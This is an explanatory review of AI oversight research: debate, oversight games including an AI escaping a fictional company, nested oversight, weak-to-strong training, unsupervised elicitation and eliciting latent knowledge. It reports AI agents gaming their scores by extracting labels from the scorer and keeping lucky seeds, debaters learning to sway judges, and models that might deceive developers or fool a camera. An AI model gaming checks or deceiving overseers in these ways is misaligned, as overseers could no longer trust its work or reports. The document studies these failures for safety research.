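Researchers test debate on code and mathematics because they can check which debater was right. Arcadia Alignment argues that if debate training can't help on checkable tasks, it almost certainly won't help on fuzzy ones. Success on checkable tasks is weaker evidence about fuzzy ones. One failing input can settle a dispute about a program, but a flaw in a research plan might be a hidden assumption, and experts could disagree about whether it matters. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will bring out such assumptions, but they didn't test this.

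Even an answer key for code can be wrong, and debate can make the error worse. In an earlier experiment with the BigCodeBench benchmark, Elasky and Nakasako's judges appeared to approve 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. One task asked for all dates in a range, including the first and last, so 1–10 January should give ten dates, but the tests expected nine. Both debaters gave ten, the judge approved, and the tests marked everyone wrong. A review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. The researchers could rewrite most of the faulty ones, but there may be no agreed way to correct the instructions for a fuzzy task.

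Marking only the final answer can also hide poor checking. In one of the trial debates on mathematics, the critic approved the most important step of a solution without verifying it. The final answer happened to be right, so the debate would have counted as a success, but it would be a failure on a task where people need to trust the reasoning.

Developers would have to design debates for fuzzy tasks without seeing most of these problems. They would notice a critic that won every debate, but they might miss a judge slowly becoming less accurate while the balance of wins stayed the same. When the DeepMind researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, they concluded that learning to persuade the judge carries over to new problems more readily than learning to solve them, probably because the judge has the same weaknesses on every question. A few tasks with exploitable verdicts could therefore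 teach a model tricks that it uses on every task.

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. The first check needs trusted labels. For fuzzy tasks, these would have to come from experts, who may disagree. Someone could still do the second check by reading transcripts.

None of these experiments tested how debate narrows a long argument down to one small step, which is the part of debate that the theorems depend on most. The DeepMind critics had at most 150 words to object to a solution that the judge could read in full. Debates that short can't show whether trained debaters would use obfuscated arguments.

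## What happens as the overseen system outgrows its overseer?

The debate experiments each used a few fixed pairs of models, so they can't show how oversight changes as the capability gap grows. Engels and colleagues varied the gap by having more than a dozen models of different strengths play oversight games against each other. Each model played both the overseer and an adversary trying to get past the overseer. From the results, they calculated two Elo ratings for each model in each game, one for each role.

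If the overseer's rating is *O* and the adversary's is *A*, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400)).

Equal Elo ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the chance to 64%, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that the Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. One point of reward in preference training corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

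### How general capability becomes skill at oversight

Engels and colleagues also give each model a general rating, using its score on Chatbot Arena. They propose that skill at a game depends on general capability in three stages. Below some level, a model can't play at all, and small improvements don't help. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line with general capability. At some higher level it stops rising, because the model already plays as well as the game allows. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw, whatever their general capability.

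They checked this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game. The programs' ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with general capability, and levelled off once models found the winning strategy.

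Between the two plateaus, the overseer's chance of winning depends on how steeply each side's skill rises with general capability. Suppose an overseer and a stronger adversary are evenly matched at some game, and both then gain 400 points of general capability, so the gap in general capability stays the same. If each general point adds half a point to the overseer's skill and a full point to the adversary's, the adversary ends up 200 points ahead in skill and the overseer wins only 24% of the time. If the slopes are reversed, the overseer wins 76% of the time. If the adversary has already reached its upper plateau, making it more capable doesn't reduce the overseer's chance of winning.

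### Results from four games

The last column of the table gives the overseer's estimated success rate when the adversary's general rating is 400 points higher. These estimates assume the overseer can use the best number of intermediate steps, as explained in the next part.

| Game | The overseer's task | Change in ratings as general capability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
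| Debate | Choose between two debaters' answers | Overseers improve, adversaries stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player has the hidden role | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Say whether a program contains a hidden malfunction | Both improve, adversaries faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseers improve, adversaries stay mostly level | 9.4% |

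Debate has by far the highest success rate at this gap, though its judge does barely better than guessing. A coin flip would be right 50% of the time in a debate, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The upward trend for judges is more encouraging. It also appeared on two of the three other question sets that Engels and colleagues tried, while on the third, neither side improved much.

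The result for Backdoor Code is less alarming than the slopes suggest, because more capable adversaries did better mainly by producing more malfunctions that worked as intended. Working malfunctions from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection than those from weaker models. If that pattern holds, the adversaries' advantage should stop growing once nearly all their attempts work.

The percentages in the last column are extrapolated from the fitted lines, not observed, because the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377 and no pair was 400 points apart. In the Backdoor Code games the models actually played, even the strongest adversaries didn't beat the weakest overseers much more than half the time.

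### Nested oversight

An overseer could supervise a slightly stronger model instead of supervising a much stronger one directly. If that succeeds, developers trust the second model and use it to oversee a third, and so on up to the system they ultimately want to oversee. Engels and colleagues call this approach *nested scalable oversight* and ask how many steps it should have. Recursive reward modelling has the same structure.

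More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the target is 800 points above the first overseer, and that skill in both roles rises one point for each general point. Suppose also that the game favours the overseer by 600 points, so that an overseer beats an equally capable adversary 97% of the time. With *n* equal steps, the chance that they all succeed is

[1 / (1 + 10^((800/*n* − 600)/400))]*ⁿ*.

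The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a game that favours neither side.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed | All succeed, if the game favours neither side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 76% | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 91% | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 95% | 65% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 40 | 96% | 46% | under 0.01% |

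In the favourable game, four steps nearly triple the chance of success. Beyond that, the gaps are small, and each extra step mostly adds a 3–5% risk of failure. Adding steps can't bring the risk per step below 3%, because an overseer sometimes loses even to an equal.

Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in the even game, so nesting only makes things worse. They also show that when the game very heavily favours the overseer, the best step size approaches 174 points, so a gap of 1,500 points would be best split into about nine steps. In three of their four games, the best number of steps grew with the gap. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, where adversaries improve faster, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step was best for larger gaps.

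Even with the best number of steps, success became less likely as the gap between overseer and system grew. In their summary of the work, Engels and colleagues say the chance of success gets close to zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, though in debate a judge can always guess.

The calculation treats failures at different steps as independent. In practice, a mistake at one step could make later ones more likely, or a later overseer could catch it. Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new system. If any failure meant losing control permanently, and each run had a 99% chance of success, the chance of avoiding failure would fall to about half after 69 runs.

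### How far to trust the curves

Extending an Elo curve can be reasonable. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted curves to the ratings of agents trained on two video games and used them to predict the ratings of agents trained with ten times as much computation. The implied win rates were off by about 6%. But the agents played the same games throughout, so the result doesn't show that a rating earned in a game of Mafia carries over to reviewing research or code.

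The general ratings are also a weak point, because Chatbot Arena measures which answers users prefer, and a model can be much more capable without being much more popular. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the rankings for mid-November 2026, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had 1503, the same as the company's older Claude Opus 4.6. If the scale had stayed fixed since early 2025, a 400-point gap would be about the difference between Gemini 4 Carbon and Google's 2023 Gemini Pro, which Engels and colleagues listed at 1131. Developers would rarely need to use such an old model as the overseer, but people can't upgrade themselves in the same way.

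The adversaries were also only told to act as adversaries and had not been trained to win. Debaters trained against a judge learn tricks that untrained debaters don't use, and training could also change the slopes. In Wargames, the escape was imaginary, and a third model decided whether it had worked.

The curves are more useful for comparing designs than for estimating the chance of losing control. A developer could test whether new rules give the overseer an advantage, and whether it grows or shrinks as both sides improve.

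### When a stronger judge helps

Elo ratings also describe an overseer's skill with a single number, but how well a judge does depends on whose work it is judging and on the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that strong generators' errors are harder to catch. They also measured each problem's difficulty by how often a range of models solved it. Judges accepted fewer right answers on harder problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught.

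A likely reason is that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the judge's own answer is more likely to be wrong, so the judge rejects correct answers that don't match. A weak overseer would face this constantly, since most of what the stronger system does would be hard for it.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally also better at judging them. The link was strongest on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, levelled off at about 65% as judges became more capable. On easy problems, strong models with similar solve rates differed widely in how accurately they judged answers.

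Zhou and colleagues then kept only the answers that a judge accepted. Replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge helped most when a weak or middling generator worked on problems of medium difficulty. It helped little on very easy or very hard problems, or when the generator was strong. With the strongest generator in this comparison, even filtering with GPT-4o raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points.

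These judges are old, and current ones would probably do better on the same problems. But the generators have improved too, which is the more lasting worry. A better judge helps least with strong generators, the ones that most need oversight.

### A different model instead of a stronger one

Another option is a judge that makes different mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprising one model's answer is to another. If one model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, a second model that assigns a high probability to "1941" will assign a low one to "1942". For longer answers, they averaged the surprise over all the tokens. The check takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to generate any text.

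On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the first model's wrong answers were more surprising to the second model than its right ones 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The first model's own uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones only 59% of the time. Using a much more accurate second model made no detectable difference, and some of the best results came from pairing models of similar size from different developers.

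Models of similar size can still differ in ability. In one of those pairs, the first model answered 56% of the questions correctly and the second 72%. With 15 pairs at most, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit from a stronger checker.

On TriviaQA, which asks for facts without giving options, a stronger checker clearly did help. Pairs with a large difference in accuracy scored 78% on average, compared with 59% for pairs with a small one. A checker of similar ability may lack the same facts as the model it checks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, there was no clear trend. A simpler method, having the second model solve the problem and seeing whether the answers matched, scored 90% there, against 62% for surprise, but it needs an overseer that can do the task.

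In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first. The experiment therefore supports using a different model of similar ability as a checker on some tasks, but it didn't test whether a weaker model can catch a stronger one's mistakes.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Whether a different model helps depends on how different its mistakes are. As with the two NeurIPS committees, any measure of this must allow for agreement by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5.

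Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and account for the models' confidence. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and describes two models from different companies, with no announced connection, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

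Goel and colleagues also found that all nine judge models they tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of written answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model did worse on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 41% right compared with Llama's 51%. They caution that the link between similarity and favourable judgments is a correlation, and that multiple-choice questions may not represent the open-ended work people want to oversee.

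Adding more judges has limited value if they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters.

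This is awkward for nested oversight, where each model oversees one only slightly stronger than itself. If developers train both in much the same way, they may share many of the same blind spots. Using models from different developers is the obvious remedy, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it does surprisingly little. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

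*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, while lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues saw correlations fall by about 0.1 when they paired models from different families. With one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between the models mattered more than which family they came from.

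An overseer without an answer key can find some errors that two models share by asking both about opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the overseer can't tell their answers from correct ones. Training models to answer such pairs consistently can therefore leave this check catching almost no errors, even if the models still accept the same false claims.

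## What can be done when the judge has no advantage?

If an overseer can't recognise good answers to a hard task, even with help from critics or debaters, it can't reliably reward them. But the system may already have the ability to do the task from its original training, which for a language model means predicting enormous amounts of text. Developers then only need a way to bring out that ability. Researchers have tried training on labels that are often wrong, training on easier cases, looking for answers that are consistent with each other, and examining a model's internal workings.

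### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* happens when a strong model does better than the weaker supervisor whose labels it learned from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI by using a small model in place of a human supervisor:

1. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
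2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

They scored the student by the performance gap recovered, the same measure as in the DeepMind debate experiment:

(student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score),

where the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 12 of the 30 points, or 40% of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would recover 0%.

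A student model can outperform its supervisor because it doesn't have to learn the task from the supervisor's labels. A model that can write complicated code can probably also tell, to some extent, whether code does what the user wanted. The labels only have to indicate that this is what it should judge. If the supervisor's mistakes follow no simple pattern, the intended rule may be easier to learn than the mistakes.

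The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest supervisor, the strongest student typically recovered about 25%. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, though it helped to train a series of increasingly large models, each on the previous one's labels.

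The results were worst when the student acted as a reward model for ChatGPT. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training through a series of models didn't help. This is discouraging because preference training depends on reward models.

One problem was that students learned their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap for reward models and 15 for language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

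A supervisor doesn't need to judge better than the student it trains, but its labels still have to be informative. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on the student's error that depend on how accurate the supervisor is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why oversight could be harder in practice than in their experiments. Future models will probably know a lot about how people judge things, which would make it easy for them to imitate human mistakes. The student models in the experiments were also originally trained on text that included people doing similar tasks well, but no such text may exist for tasks beyond human ability.

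### Agents that search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic reported much better results from having AI agents look for training methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked separately but shared findings and code. They had to get a model with 4 billion parameters to choose the better of two chat responses, using labels from a model with half a billion parameters.

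Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Many of the agents' methods used the student's own knowledge to decide which labels to trust. One method, which recovered 75% of the gap, favoured examples whose labels matched those of examples with similar internal representations in the student, and trained the student on the best half. Another recovered 93%, partly by rewarding the student for giving the same verdict when the two responses swapped places.

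The researchers then tried two of the methods on new tasks, adjusting only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code. The other recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect their way of getting the model's initial opinions was too crude.

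The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests, or worked out which model had written each program and which models were usually right.
- Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result.
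- Some extracted correct labels from the scoring system. They changed one prediction, left the rest alone and checked whether the score went up.

The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, and they had chosen the chat task for the main search because it was harder to game.

Even without cheating, the 97% figure is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made their test data part of the process of choosing between methods. The results on new tasks are better evidence, but they are less consistent.

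The agents' methods didn't train on correct labels, but the search for those methods depended on scores based on correct labels. A task that nobody can judge would have no such scores, so developers would have to find a method on tasks they can check and trust it to work on tasks they can't. The same limitation applies to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner used similar agents to reduce failures that public benchmarks already measure.

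### Training on easy cases

Developers could avoid bad labels by training only on cases that people can judge. For example, they could train a model to find mistakes in short proofs and then use it on proofs too long for anyone to check. The judge needs to be reliable only on the short proofs. The method depends on *easy-to-hard generalisation*, meaning that what the model learns from easy cases also improves its work on hard ones.

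Studies from 2024 disagreed about how well this works. Hase and colleagues, in one of the more hopeful studies, found that training on easy questions often worked about as well as training on hard ones, even when the test questions were hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this with a finer measure of difficulty. They estimated how hard each question was from the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions, using a method from educational testing. The method has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with a model competing against a question.

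Researchers sorted each set of questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on levels close to the one the model had trained on. The benefit shrank on more distant levels, and some models did worse than they had with no training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models trained on the easiest level improved on nearby levels but quickly got worse from about the middle level upwards.

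This weakens the case for easy-to-hard training, though it doesn't directly test what an overseer would do. An overseer would choose cases that are easy for people to judge, while Kordi and colleagues ranked questions by how hard they were for models. Difficulty for people had little to do with difficulty for models. A question's school grade, for example, was a poor guide to how often models got it wrong. Kordi and colleagues think this helps explain the earlier optimism, since questions that looked hard to people may have been easy for the models.

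The training method may matter too. Kordi and colleagues trained models to reproduce correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training this way on small planning problems didn't help with larger ones, but that every other method tested did help, and reinforcement learning helped most. But those problems all follow the same procedure, so transfer is easier than between, say, simple and advanced physics.

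Skill at judging could also transfer from easy problems to harder ones better than skill at answering. Kordi and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which reward models trained on easy problems could still be useful on harder ones, although models trained to solve the easy problems didn't necessarily get better at solving the harder ones. Transfer in judging would be more useful for oversight, but Kordi and colleagues didn't train any reward models.

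Even if training on easy cases helps, models do worse without hard ones. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on hard problems outperformed those trained on easy problems at every level of difficulty.

### Looking for answers that fit together

*Unsupervised elicitation* uses no labels from people or weaker models. It relies on the idea that true answers should agree with each other. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a set of statements as true or false, and looked for the labels with the highest score on

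*α* × (sum of log *P*(each label | all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions).

The first term measures how well the model can predict each label after seeing the rest, and *α* sets the term's weight. If the model gives each of four labels a 90% probability, the log probabilities sum to about −0.4, compared with about −2.0 if it gives each 60%. The second term penalises labels that can't all be right, such as "response A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Without this penalty, the model could get a high score by labelling every statement true.

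There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. It gives a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. It changes labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. It keeps the new labels if the score goes up. If the score goes down, it sometimes keeps them anyway, but less and less often as the search continues.

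The search can correct early mistakes by returning to examples that already have labels. The model then trains on the final set of labeled examples. The table compares this with training on external labels.

| Task | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Tell facts from common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
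| Choose the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% |
| Tell which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |

The last task is the most relevant to oversight, because people labeled only 60% of the blog posts correctly, so human labels would have been nearly useless for training. A model trained on its own labels did about as well as one trained on correct labels.

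Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code. However, the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they wouldn't reflect mistakes that this model also failed to detect.

The method can find only ideas the model already uses. In one test, the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this rule and scored no better than chance.

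A more serious problem is that falsehoods can fit together too. Suppose a model labels health claims according to what most people believe. If most people think going out with wet hair causes colds, it will label that claim true and the opposite claim false. The labels contain no contradictions, and each is easy to predict from the others because all follow popular opinion. The search cannot distinguish these labels from true ones.

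*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) showed that this kind of confusion happens in practice. The researchers tested a method related to the one above that needs less compute, along with several that look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. When the task was to judge the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. When mathematics problems included a character who agreed with one of two solutions at random, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. The researchers suggest that the methods find whatever feature is most prominent to the model, whether or not the instructions specify it.

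The methods also had trouble with rare dangers. When all or nearly all the training examples were harmless computer commands, none of the methods that relied on those examples became good at spotting malicious ones. A detector trained only on easy comparisons of numbers did much better with a large model, ranking a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one 87% of the time, but only 67% of the time with a smaller model. Combining consistency with easy labelled examples helped only sometimes.

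The methods were also about as confident in their verdicts on political opinions, which have no right answer, as in their verdicts on mathematics.

Unsupervised elicitation doesn't need a judge to produce labels, but someone still has to find out which idea the labels represent. Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept that people would have to check that a model has understood their intentions, perhaps with help from critiques. In the tests by Canavan and colleagues, some detectors could separate statements into two groups but not identify which group was true, so the researchers used correct labels to decide.

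### Getting a model to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of getting a model to report facts that it has worked out but that people can't see. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and chooses actions that lead to video in which the diamond looks safe to people. Many of these series of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. But if the system can predict exactly what the camera will show, it must have taken the picture into account.

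Developers could train a *reporter* that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on simple cases where people know the answer, but two very different reporters would get all of these right. A *direct translator* puts what the system has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. When a thief fools the camera, the direct translator will report that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator will report that it is safe.

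Nothing in the training data favours the direct translator. If people make even a few mistakes in the training answers, the data favours the human simulator, which would make the same mistakes. Burns and colleagues had the same worry about student models learning to imitate their supervisors.

Extra cameras would make the system harder to fool, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a method that works in the worst case. One researcher proposes a way to train the reporter, and another tries to describe a situation where that method would fail. This standard is very demanding, and a counterexample shows only that training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually would.

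A working reporter would make judging much easier, since a person who can't follow a plan can still understand the answer to "Is the diamond still there?" But the person would have to trust the reporter, and correct answers to easy questions aren't enough to justify that trust.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center, which published the diamond example, now has a programme for estimating how often a model will fail catastrophically, even if it has never done so in testing. If a model fails once in a million uses, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 tests will produce no failures. If people then use it a billion times, it will fail about a thousand times.

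The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how to estimate a rare risk with fewer tests. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million outputs. If the conditions are independent, all three will hold together once in 10¹⁸ outputs. Estimating how often each condition holds separately takes only about three million tests, while waiting for a catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸.

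The shortcut is safe only if the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true rate is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The Center therefore wants to work out from a model's structure how its parts affect each other. People wouldn't need to understand the resulting explanation, which could be as large as the model, because an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate.

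*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) sets out the full plan. Developers would record structure as it forms during training, use it to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. The central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is roughly that for any type of network, calculating from structure can be at least as accurate as running random tests for the same amount of time. The Center expects calculation to do much better than random tests on trained networks, which have more structure to use.

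So far, the Center has beaten random testing on wide, simple networks with random weights, as it reports in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. Those networks are untrained, and the Center has not yet extended the method to the kind of model people use.

The plan also needs a way to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Winer lists "something to align to" among its requirements, meaning a precise mathematical function that scores a model's outputs. A developer could build a detector out of existing AI systems, but the Alignment Research Center notes that a smarter model could fool it. An estimate of how often the detector will flag an output doesn't cover catastrophes that it fails to recognise. Detecting catastrophes is easier than recognising good research, but the plan still depends on a judge.

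### How anyone would know that it had worked

The usual objection to these approaches is that developers can't confirm that a model does a hard task well unless they can judge it. Canavan and colleagues warn that if people use unsupervised elicitation to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, they may not learn that it doesn't work until something goes badly wrong.

Developers could train a model in some hard fields that experts can judge and test it in others. Ansh, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, argues that the tasks people can judge aren't always easier than the ones they can't. Designing secure cryptography, for example, might be as hard as making AI safe, but people have spent much longer learning how to evaluate it. A model trained on such tasks would have to transfer its skills to a new subject, but not to a higher level of difficulty. Ansh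 expects this kind of transfer to be easier and to be enough for a while, though not forever.

Such tests are worth doing, but they provide limited assurance. If a method fails in a quarter of all fields, it still has about a 6% chance of working in all ten fields picked at random. The field that developers care about may also differ from all the fields they can test. In Anthropic's study, a method that recovered most of the gap on chat and mathematics did harm on code.

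Another reply is that a good theory of generalisation could predict when transfer will work. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that making a model's answers more consistent improves them if the original model already approximates the process that produced the data well. But developers can't easily check that condition on a task that nobody can judge.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a warning sign that is easier to observe. They trained models by reinforcement learning with few examples, with errors in the rewards, or with rewards based on the models' own outputs. Reward and performance on new problems rose together for a long time in models that learned something general, whereas the reward quickly reached its maximum in models that only memorised. Developers don't need an answer key to see how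 fast the reward rises, but the researchers needed answer keys to link a fast rise to memorisation.

Developers can also combine these approaches with assisted judging. Ansh suggests letting people ask a model to criticise two responses before they choose between them, then training a reward model only on the choices they felt confident about. The judge needs some advantage on only some of the examples, which is less than ordinary preference training requires. But the judge's confidence must also be a reliable sign of being right, and people in the sandwiching trial were overconfident.

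In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a strong model's work, and the strong model learns from the criticism. The weak model doesn't have to solve the task or give an overall verdict. The strong model's scores on tests of reasoning and alignment kept improving during training. Those tests had known answers, so this result, too, has to transfer to tasks without them.

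All of these replies are weaker if the model is deliberately deceiving its developers. It could recognise the tasks that experts can judge, do them honestly and cheat on the rest. Ansh doesn't see how developers could become confident that weak-to-strong training works on such a model. A commenter on the post thought assisted judging had a better chance, because developers can test it against models they have told to undermine it.

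## Can a task be changed so that its result becomes checkable?

Developers can also keep the same judge and ask the system for something easier to judge. For example, a judge can ask for a number's prime factors instead of searching for them. AI systems can make other kinds of work easier to check in at least four ways.

| The system supplies | The judge's job | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
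| A formal proof | Run a proof checker | The proven statement isn't the one people wanted |
| A solution written for easy checking | Read it | A flaw is subtle enough to get past the reader |
| An answer to mark against a list of criteria | Mark each item | The list leaves out something important |
| Predictions about future experiments | Compare them with the results | The experiments don't test the claim that matters |

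### Proofs that a computer can check

A *proof assistant* is software for writing mathematics in a formal language. Every step has to follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules, and a small program called the checker verifies each step. If earlier steps establish that all multiples of 4 are even and that *n* is a multiple of 4, the checker accepts that *n* is even. If either of those steps is missing, it rejects the conclusion, however obvious it seems. The person running the checker doesn't need to understand the proof.

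In *Prediction*, an essay on AI and verified software, Kleppmann (2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes a nonsensical proof, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. It is almost impossible to get a false proof past the checker, which is short and has itself been verified.

In September 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes an ordinary write-up and a proof in the formal language Lean. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that putting it into Lean and checking it took another 17.

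Anyone can run the checker on this proof, but they still need to know which theorem it proves. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) explains that the theorem lets a smooth outside force act on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that the equations can break down without any outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. A computer can check versions of both proofs, but someone has to read the theorem statements to see that they answer different questions.

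### What Claude proved about 123 software libraries

*Formal verification* means proving that a program behaves as intended. It starts with a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. One of the best-known examples is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to Kleppmann, seL4 had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and verifying them had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for every line of code.

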